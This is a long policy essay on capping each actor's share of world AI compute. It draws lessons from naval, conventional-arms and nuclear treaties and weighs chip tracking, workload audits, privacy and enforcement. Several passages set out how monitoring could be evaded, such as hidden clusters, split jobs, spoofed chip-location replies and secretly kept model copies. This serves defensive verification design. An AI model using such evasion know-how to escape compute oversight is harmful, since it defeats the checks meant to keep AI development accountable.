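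Many Japanese officers had always resented Japan's lower ratio. In the 1930s, as Maurer and Maurer explain, Japan's naval leaders concluded that Americans preoccupied with the Depression would not pay for a large navy. Japan demanded the same limit as Britain and the United States. They refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936, which limited battleship guns to 14 inches but let the limit rise if a member of the earlier treaty stayed out. In 1937 Japan began *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

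Britain made a separate agreement with Germany in 1935 that came closer to a share cap, because the limit moved with the size of the British fleet. Germany could build up to 35% of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, so if Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add 35,000. For submarines the limit was 45%, though Germany could match the Commonwealth's tonnage if it decided it needed more. The German fleet was still small, so the agreement permitted a large increase. Germany had not reached 35% when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, but it had cheated on the size of individual ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at nearly 42,000.

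Under the Washington treaty, the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships. Tight budgets would probably have stopped some of them anyway, especially in Britain and Japan. But the United States could have afforded to outbuild both, and Maurer and Maurer think that President Harding could have got a naval buildup through Congress if the other two had refused to settle. So the treaty's main effect was probably to keep the strongest power from pulling ahead.

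The R Street Institute draws a gloomier lesson. When Japan left, the remaining parties had spent years designing their navies around limits that their rival no longer observed. But leaving gave Japan an advantage for only about five years. By the end of the 1930s the United States had ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, and Japan attacked in 1941 before its head start ran out. An actor that left an AI cap might need much less time to gain a decisive lead.

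### A third of the tanks in Europe

The closest precedent for a share cap is the "sufficiency rule" in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which held each state to roughly a third of the heavy weapons that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could have between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The limit was closer to two fifths for aircraft and helicopters. According to the official American analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, the rule was meant to prevent any one state from having an "overwhelming preponderance" of the weapons most useful in a large surprise attack. The Soviet holdings in the table come from a treaty history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

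| Weapon | Total allowed to both alliances | Limit for one state | Limit as a share of the total | Soviet holdings, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 29,348 |
| Artillery pieces | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,330 |

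Only the Soviet Union was close to these limits. The United States had 5,904 tanks in the area, and the treaty did not count those it kept in North America. The United States therefore gave up nothing by accepting a one-third rule.

The drafters wrote the shares as fixed numbers, so a state with 13,300 tanks would have complied even if every other state had scrapped its own. A true share cap would have prohibited that. States also couldn't use one another's unused allowances without agreement. In the American analysis's example, the United States is entitled to 1,000 tanks but keeps only 500. If the alliance has already divided up its whole allowance, Germany can't add 500 tanks unless another member agrees to lower its own maximum. Every state had to declare a maximum for each type of weapon so that everyone would know which member was responsible if an alliance exceeded its limit.

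The Soviet Union began working around the limits before the treaty was signed. It moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. In Hansard (1991), a British minister concedes that this was legal but worries about a threatening stockpile just outside the treaty area.

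The Soviet Union also relabelled some of its remaining forces, turning three army divisions into naval infantry and giving 813 tanks to a new coastal defence force. Soviet officials argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units, although its counting rule included every tank in the area unless a listed exception applied. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told his Soviet counterpart, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the dispute was over.

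In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval weapons toward its cap and to destroy or convert an equal number elsewhere, including 933 tanks. It also promised to get rid of 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia inherited the promise and missed the deadline, citing the cost, though it later finished destroying the tanks.

Counting was contentious even for objects as big as tanks. American officials suspected that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. Within two months, American intelligence had reduced the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. Most of the "missing" equipment had gone east, as Soviet officials had said. Figures in a letter from their foreign minister to Baker had already supported that account.

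After the treaty took effect, the parties carried out about 6,000 inspections through 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. They also eliminated more than 52,000 weapons, and about 18,000 cuts went beyond what the treaty required. Graef notes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that other estimates exceed 70,000 weapons, depending on the period covered.

Much of this disarmament would probably have happened anyway. In December 1988, nearly two years before the signing, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and its own western regions. Soviet tank numbers in the treaty area fell by half between July 1988 and the signing, from 41,580 to 20,694. NATO countries also went well below their limits as the Cold War ended. The treaty's clearest contribution was that governments destroyed weapons in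 front of foreign inspectors, which made the cuts harder to reverse than parking the tanks in Siberia would have. The inspections also gave neighbours reliable information while the Soviet Union was breaking up.

The one-third limit never restrained any state while it was in force. It took effect in late 1995, 40 months after the rest of the treaty. The Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, and eight successor states had divided its allowance. Russia's part was 28,216 weapons, about half of the 53,650 that the sufficiency rule allowed any one state. The treaty shows that 22 governments could agree on a share limit and define it precisely, but not whether a state would stay under one when it had the means and a strong reason to exceed it.

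Other disputes brought the treaty down. Separate limits on Europe's northern and southern flanks restricted where Russia could station equipment inside its own borders, and relaxing them in 1996 did not fully satisfy Russia. NATO took in the Baltic states, whose forces were not limited because the treaty had no procedure for admitting new parties. The 1999 revision would have solved that problem, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

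In December 2007 Russia stopped reporting its holdings in detail and stopped accepting inspections. Its last detailed figures, from that January, put it within its overall limits. The United States and other NATO members stopped giving Russia their data in 2011. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on 150 days' notice. Russia left in November 2023, while it was fighting in Ukraine, and NATO countries then suspended their obligations. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, explained that the treaty restricted the allies' plans and exercises but no longer restricted Russia.

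### Nuclear launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear forces in a 1972 agreement reached through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They counted launchers, mainly missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could see them. The agreement held the Soviet Union to about 2,350 launchers and the United States to about 1,700. The Americans could accept the lower limit partly because they had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

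The limits counted each launcher once, however many warheads its missile carried. The American Minuteman III could carry three, each aimed at a different target, so replacing 500 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs added 1,000 warheads and no launchers. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The Soviet Union followed the United States in deploying missiles with multiple warheads. The launcher limits made these missiles more attractive, but the United States had been testing them since 1968, before the limits, largely to get past missile defences and reach more targets.

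Later negotiators tried to count the warheads too. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads. Satellites couldn't show what was inside a missile's nose cone, so the treaty counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if that type had ever been tested with them. The Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments largely observed it until 1986.

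The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and let inspectors examine missiles on site. But a bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry many more. New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and capped total launchers and bombers at 800 (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). It still counted each bomber as one warhead, but inspectors could now check how many warheads a missile carried, on up to 18 visits a year.

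Limits on offensive weapons also depended on limits on defence. Suppose a country wants 200 of its warheads to get through after suffering a surprise attack. If its rival has no defences, 200 warheads must survive the attack. If its rival has 800 interceptors that each stop one warhead, 1,000 must survive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

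The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. An AI cap could fail in a similar way. A country that accepted a limit on attack drones might abandon it if a rival built a defence that could shoot most of them down.

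It is hard to say how many warheads the treaties removed, because the ceilings of 1972 were close to what each side already had or was building, and the large reductions came after the Cold War had ended. Through the treaties, each government learned what the other had, so neither needed to build against the worst it could imagine. The two countries still have nearly 90% of the world's nuclear weapons between them, or almost 45% each on average, so the treaties did not bring either one near a one-third share.

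New START broke down before it expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and demanded that the United States stop helping Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing the limits if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up, according to The Moscow Times (2026). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s.

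No replacement is in sight. Trump has called for a better treaty, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wants it to include China. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. A Russian deputy foreign minister said the next day that there were no grounds yet for early negotiations, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that both the United States and Russia will deploy more weapons.

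The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recommends that China, Russia, the United States, France and Britain freeze their nuclear forces to allow time for negotiations. A freeze would leave China far behind the United States and Russia. Maurer and Maurer argued in 2023 that China wants near-parity with the United States and would not accept real limits before reaching it. The actor with the second-most compute could object to a freeze on AI chips for the same reason.

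### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders could see battleships, silos and tanks, and they can see large data centres, but they can't see the models running inside. R Street Institute compares an AI treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history, and South Africa and Iraq later turned out to have had secret programmes too. This is a fair warning about any limit on AI research. For chips, the nuclear treaties are a more useful precedent, because SALT II dealt with hidden warheads by assuming the worst about every missile of a given type. A cap could likewise count every chip capable of running frontier AI, whatever its owner said it was used for, though inspectors would still have to find the chips.

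AI changes much faster than any of these weapons did. The Washington treaty was based on a battleship life of 20 years and scheduled a conference on new technology after eight. The European treaty gave governments 40 months to reach their limits. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be more than 50 times as large after 40 months. That growth would make a cap based on fixed numbers useless almost immediately, but it would make a phased share cap easier to meet than the naval one. Nearly all the chips would be new by then, so a leader could come down to its limit by buying a smaller part of each year's production, without scrapping anything.

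Governments in the 1920s also saved money by disarming, because battleships were expensive to run and earned nothing. AI chips bring in revenue, and many of their uses have nothing to do with power over anyone. The naval treaty's rule on merchant ships is one model for civilian equipment. It let the ships stay in service but banned most preparations for arming them. This was reasonable because a converted merchant ship would still have been a poor match for a battleship, but a data centre that serves hospitals today could be used to design weapons tomorrow on the same chips.

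Another difference is that the governments that signed these treaties owned the weapons and could order their officers to scrap them, whereas most AI compute belongs to a few American companies. The Washington treaty did reach private business to some extent, because it made each government answerable for what shipyards in its jurisdiction built, including ships for foreign customers. A government could answer for its cloud companies' chips in the same way. But the companies' shareholders would demand compensation, and the companies might move some of their data centres to countries outside the agreement.

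The number of parties matters because a share cap needs a world total. Two countries can agree to have 1,550 warheads each without counting anyone else's, as the United States and Russia did in New START, but such a deal is harder to sustain when a third country is catching up. In AI, the United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. But they are much less equal than the nuclear powers were. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so equal ceilings would require a very large concession from one side.

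The best precedent for such a concession is the Soviet one. Under the European treaty, the Warsaw Pact expected to destroy more than 34,600 weapons and NATO about 3,700. The Soviet Union's allies had agreed to its limit of 13,150 tanks, which was 68% below what it had in the area in 1988. To come down to one third of the world's compute, the United States would have to cut its holdings by about 81% if nobody else's grew. The Soviet Union accepted its cut when its economy was failing and its alliance was falling apart, whereas the United States would have to accept one while it was ahead and still growing.

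## Could anyone tell if an actor secretly exceeded the cap?

If the United States and China cooperated fully, inspectors could probably find nearly all of the world's AI chips today, because most are in very large data centres and one company makes about nine in ten of the most advanced ones. Finding out what the chips are doing would be much harder, and both tasks will probably get harder over time.

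Inspectors would also have to track chips inside the United States, because a share cap would bind that country first. Governments and chipmakers have developed most of today's tracking tools to keep American chips out of China. Chinese inspectors would need to verify the chips in Virginia and Texas, and they would have little reason to trust data sent by an American chip to an American agency. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to develop methods that both countries would trust, and cautions that the existing ones vary in maturity.

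### Following a chip from the factory

AI chips are easiest to count where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so its production records would give inspectors a fairly complete count of new chips. TSMC already keeps these records for commercial use, but no treaty gives inspectors access to them. The records can also name the wrong buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC presumably counted those chips correctly but attributed them to the wrong owners.

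Chips are harder to track after they are sold. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, some through universities and others through Southeast Asia. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. That works for a few suspicious shipments but not for millions of chips. A central registry of every chip's owner and location would be more useful, but it is only a proposal.

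A registry would need a way to check that chips are where their owners say they are. In the most promising method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away, or about 100 if the signal goes through optical fibre. An article in the Washington Examiner points out that smugglers can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so tampering with the timing only makes the chip look further away. They could still cheat by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and having a machine near the server answer in its place.

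Location checks for chips exist only on a small scale. Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, and the company plans to require location checks for cloud firms outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so an inspector could tell whether a chip was in Singapore or Shanghai but not which of two neighbouring data centres held it.

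Experts disagree about how much these checks are worth. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from an AI policy think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the cost manageable but "non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends using the signals as leads and sending people to investigate. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times the chip changes hands. This approach also seems right for enforcing a cap, since a chip that stops replying could be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre.

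A chip's location may not reveal who is using it. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have used restricted chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the US Commerce Department announced rules against this in November 2026. If a cap limited how much compute an actor used, inspectors would need the cloud companies' customer records as well as the chips' locations.

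Some data centres might not appear in any records, but satellites and electricity data could help find the large ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need 350 megawatts before cooling, about what nearly 300,000 American homes use. Almost all of this energy leaves the building as heat. An actor hiding a data centre could build it beside a power station and cool the chips with river water. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, China runs a covert programme under a hydroelectric dam. A cluster of 5,000 chips is much easier to hide because it needs only 3.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, which makes the same amount of computing easier to hide.

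Military sites are especially hard to check. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects governments to resist inspections there whether or not they are hiding anything, so their rivals can't confirm that nothing is hidden. He suggests satellite images, power data and supply-chain records as less intrusive checks. He cites the START inspections as a sign that the resistance need not be permanent.

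A secret programme also needs people, and some of them may reveal it. The United Nations paper lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify AI developers' claims. Barnett says that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview these researchers regularly. But a covert project staffed mainly by AI systems would have few employees to report it.

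The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's permission. A finished AI model may also contain clues about the hardware behind it. Researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such evidence can show that an actor has forbidden chips, but it reveals little about how many.

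### What are the chips doing?

If a cap counts only chips owned, inspectors just have to find the chips and identify their owners. If it counts compute used, they also have to know who is running what. The most detailed scheme for this is verified compute allocation disclosures, which AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026 to check whether AI companies were slowing down. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors would confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using any other compute.

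Larsen and Dean describe a system in which a company would log every job with its user, chip type, time and chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also keep the code and datasets, and note any AI agents the job started. For customers' jobs, it would record the model and the amount of text processed, and keep a transcript unless the customer's agreement forbade this. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable.

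The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in this category were really going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one disguised project about 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, a single sample would include one about 45% of the time, but a year of samples would almost certainly include at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from the company's description, and the company would have an incentive to make it look unremarkable.

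Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could withstand determined cheating. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat, but nobody has run the system, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They are particularly worried that companies would do research on outside compute or misclassify it.

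Whether a 6% error is tolerable depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company is allowed to use 15% of its compute for capabilities research. If the error is 6% of all its compute, the true figure could be 21%, and a regulator who wanted to be sure of 15% would have to set the limit at 9%. If the error is 6% of the research figure, the true figure would be at most about 16%. The first kind of error could make a limit on research useless. A cap on each actor's share of the world's compute is less sensitive to it, because moving work from one category to another doesn't change the company's total compute use, though using hidden outside compute does.

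Technical checks could make auditors less dependent on a company's own logs. In one approach, an auditor takes a sample of a server's answers and recomputes them with the model the company says it is running. The results never match perfectly because chips round numbers slightly differently, so prototypes accept a mismatch of about 1%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes an objection that this might let a cheat produce 1% of the answers with a secret model, and a reply that mismatches are counted by word or piece of a word, so an answer written entirely by another model would contain far more than 1%. The reply seems right, although a cheat might still slip a few chosen words into genuine answers.

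An actor could also hide a large computing job by splitting it into many small ones that look harmless. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this from what they can observe. Detection would be harder if the pieces ran at several providers under different names.

None of these workload checks is ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown, and that better tools would let them run again. A share cap can't rely on shutdowns, because it is meant to let everyone keep using their share. Until the tools improve, drafters would do better to cap the chips an actor owns or controls. IFP wants the American government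 to coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a sensible place to test the tools.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

Plan A's team estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The estimate assumes that the United States and China both want to find the chips and can make the companies in the supply chain cooperate. The two governments would locate the giant data centres directly and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would go only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did.

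In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. Many owners would presumably hold them, and the scenario's covert project has about 500,000. The team thinks such a project would progress slowly because it has so little compute, though its speed also depends on how many better algorithms it can copy from others. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". The 98.5% is therefore a reasonable starting point for planning, but it isn't a measured detection rate.

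Drafters can allow for missing chips by setting the legal limit below the share they actually fear. Suppose they want to be certain that nobody truly holds more than a third, and inspectors can't find a fraction u of the world's chips. In the worst case, one actor owns all the missing chips. If it also has a share d of the visible ones, its true share is

u + d(1 − u)

To keep this at or below one third, d must be at most (1/3 − u)/(1 − u). The last column of the table gives the smallest number of actors that could together own all the visible chips without any of them exceeding this lower limit.

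| Chips inspectors can't find | Highest safe share of visible chips | Fewest owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 3 |
| 1.5% | 32.3% | 4 |
| 5% | 29.8% | 4 |
| 10% | 25.9% | 4 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 6 |
| 33.3% | 0% | None possible |

Under Plan A's estimate, the allowance lowers each actor's limit by only about one percentage point. Even that reduction prevents exactly three powers from holding everything, which is the simplest arrangement under a one-third cap. If inspectors miss a fifth of the chips, the safe limit is half of what the drafters wanted, and honest actors are held to it because someone else might be cheating.

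The worst case is very pessimistic, since smuggled chips would rarely all belong to one actor. If inspectors miss 10% of chips and drafters assume that no actor has more than half of the missed chips, the safe limit rises from 25.9% to 31.5%. That assumption needs evidence, because a national government hiding its own chips could easily have most of them.

### Hidden chips under a cap and under a ban

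A small hidden stock of AI chips gives its owner much less of an advantage under a share cap than under a total ban, which is one of the best practical arguments for a cap. If three actors lawfully divide Plan A's 200 million H100-equivalents equally, each has about 67 million. One that secretly adds 500,000 raises its share from 33.3% to 33.5%. If a ban had eliminated all other AI chips, the same 500,000 would be all the AI compute in the world, and their owner might be able to do things nobody else could.

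It assumes that everyone gets about equally good AI from a given amount of compute. Barnett cites estimates of the annual gain from better algorithms that range from threefold to 60-fold. At threefold, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need algorithms about four and a half years ahead to match a rival with 67 million. At 60-fold, it would need a lead of about 14 months.

But a cheating actor wouldn't have to fight with its hidden chips alone, because it could use them for secret research and then run its discoveries on its lawful third. The research might need very few chips, since Barnett's earlier study of training methods suggests that about half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. No inspector could hope to find every cluster of that size. The actor could end up far ahead even if, by the official count, it had barely exceeded the cap or hadn't exceeded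 it at all.

Plan A tries to limit this danger by making research public and by letting AI improve mainly through more compute. A covert project can't copy 67 million chips the way it can copy a better algorithm.

Some dangerous tasks need very little compute. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. An actor could train a very dangerous model lawfully, promise to delete it and keep a copy on an unmonitored cluster. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Rivals' large stocks of chips would help them defend against such a model only if they had time to respond.

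In one way, cheating is easier to detect under a ban than under a cap. A ban would leave almost no advanced robots or AI chips in the world, so new factories designed by a secret AI system would stand out, whereas under a cap they might look like everyone else's.

A government might cheat even if it didn't expect to win. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argues that China would benefit from signing Plan A and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. The incentive could be stronger under a share cap, which would hold back the leader far more than the runner-up.

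### Keeping watch for decades

A permanent cap would need inspections that work for as long as the cap lasts. Barnett describes several hard-to-reverse ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He is mainly concerned with bans on large training runs, which fail once dangerous models no longer need large runs. A share cap doesn't depend on any fixed threshold, so part of his argument doesn't apply, but his warnings about losing track of hardware still apply.

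Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smaller countries are rapidly acquiring more chips, some of them smuggled. Falling prices would let more actors afford hidden clusters. If 500,000 H100-equivalents cost $10 billion today and the price halved every two and a half years, the same capacity would cost about $10 million in 25 years. It would be a much smaller share of the world's total by then, but better algorithms might let it do things that no data centre can do today.

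Distributed training, which lets scattered clusters train one model together, would make small clusters matter more. The draft treaty in an earlier proposal exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring. An actor with 31,250 clusters of that size would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, and with good enough distributed training it could use them together. Governments could lower the exemption, limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett doubts that internet providers would catch a competent adversary this way.

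New chip makers would undermine the count of chips at the factory. Barnett thinks they are unlikely to appear soon, because advanced chipmaking is very complex and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. That is reassuring for a ten-year agreement, but a permanent cap would have to last beyond those decades, and China already has strong reasons to build a supply chain that foreigners can't monitor.

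False alarms would also accumulate. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly reported a breach once per 1,000 checks, they would raise 12 false alarms a year and 600 in 50 years. Someone would have to decide whether each one was a bookkeeping mistake or part of a secret project. The American overestimate of missing Soviet weapons in 1990 took up to two months to correct, and rivals facing fast AI progress might not wait that long. Inspectors could also start ignoring alarms if nearly every one turned out to be false.

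Some kinds of cheating are more likely to be caught the longer they continue. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a covert project each year, it would have only a 12% chance of staying hidden for twenty years. AI could also improve the search by comparing satellite images, trade records and electricity use far more thoroughly than people can. In Plan A's scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project is left. Inspectors have the best chance of catching violations of a cap if detection improves faster than hiding does, but nobody can promise that it will for a century.

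Barnett's main practical point is that governments won't get a clear warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore recommends tracking chips, developing monitoring tools and sharing information about data centres now, even if governments never decide to use them. This advice applies equally to a share cap, since drafters can change the percentage later but may never be able to account for chips that weren't tracked from the start.

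### What the monitoring would cost in privacy

The reader who predicted Chinese cheating also objected that Plan A would give the American and Chinese governments "real-time universal monitoring of all compute". This is a serious objection to a rule intended to prevent domination, because such monitoring could help a government find dissidents or steal commercial secrets.

Defenders of monitoring have answered parts of the privacy objection. The Washington Examiner article points out that mandatory location checks would require companies to report diverted chips, not hand over customers' data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the signal method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or what it is processing. Plan A keeps the data centres that serve customers private, and Larsen and Dean would let some customers keep their transcripts out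 of the logs.

These answers are more convincing for counting and locating chips than for workload audits, because a company could use any exemption for private customers to hide forbidden work. An auditor who can't read a customer's transcripts has to trust the company that the customer isn't really its own research department. This is another reason for a cap to count ownership or control, which inspectors can check without reading anyone's conversations.

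Monitoring would probably intrude more on privacy as smaller clusters became more useful. Governments might begin by monitoring a few hundred large data centres and end up wanting to know about university laboratories and powerful home computers. Regular interviews with researchers would also be intrusive, especially in countries where people can't safely refuse to answer.

Barnett suggests keeping inspectors' work manageable by discouraging direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from cloud companies, and by keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. Both measures would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but they would also leave more of the world's chips with a few cloud companies and protect the near-monopolies that make the chips. A cap on companies' shares would work against this concentration, so its drafters would have to decide how much of it to accept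 to keep the chips countable.

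## Would a central enforcer become the very power the cap forbids?

If inspectors caught an actor exceeding the cap, someone would have to make it comply. Suppose three states each hold a third of the world's AI-enabled power and one of them builds up to 40%. An agency that had to stop it by force would need more than 40% itself, and would then be the worst violator. The enforcer dilemma is that any actor able to overpower the strongest violator must also exceed the cap, so either the cap exempts its enforcer or nobody can enforce it.

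Drafters could partly avoid this by giving the enforcer the full third and holding states to less. With three equal states, each would have about 22%, and the enforcer could overpower any one that cheated and reached 30%. But two states acting together would have 44% and could defeat it. To beat any two of the three, the enforcer would need more than 40%, which exceeds the cap. If there were many small states, the enforcer might be too strong, since it could defeat them one at a time. The dilemma is therefore hardest to escape when the enforcer has to stop coalitions as well as lone cheats.

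The dilemma also assumes that one body has to enforce the cap with its own force. The capped actors might instead enforce it on one another, or an agency might cut off a violator's supply of chips without attacking it. Several designs keep a central body and try to avoid the dilemma in other ways.

### The Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt to create such a body came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal assumed that inspections alone could not control atomic energy, so it proposed a United Nations agency that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant itself. That June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version.

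In *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), Baruch proposes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that the monopoly would also have made inspection easier, because any country with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules. An AI agency with a monopoly on large data centres would have the same advantage, but it would also have most of the world's AI compute.

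Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under his plan, no country could veto these penalties, although each of the five great powers could block sanctions in the Security Council. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He estimated that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

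He left open whose forces would carry out the punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was also vague about what would happen to the existing bombs, probably on purpose. Some people wanted to destroy them, while others wanted the United Nations to keep them for policing. The United States had only about seven in early 1946, but an agency that took them over would have been the world's only nuclear power.

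Soviet officials expected the United States to dominate the Authority. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised their delegation, wrote that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". In March 1947 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that his country could not hand the fate of its economy to an agency with an unfriendly majority, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) reports. Inspections might also have shown an attacker where Soviet atomic sites were.

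The Soviet Union also objected to the order of the steps. It would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could have kept making bombs until late in the process. The Soviet counterproposal would have banned atomic weapons first, required their destruction within three months and kept the veto. By 1948 the negotiators were discussing quotas for atomic production, which Soviet officials considered useless without a ban, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

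Many American officials didn't want international control either. Truman refused to give up the bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. Other officials wanted to keep the bombs to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, also thought Baruch put too much emphasis on the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the plan, which in practice would have made the United States the enforcer.

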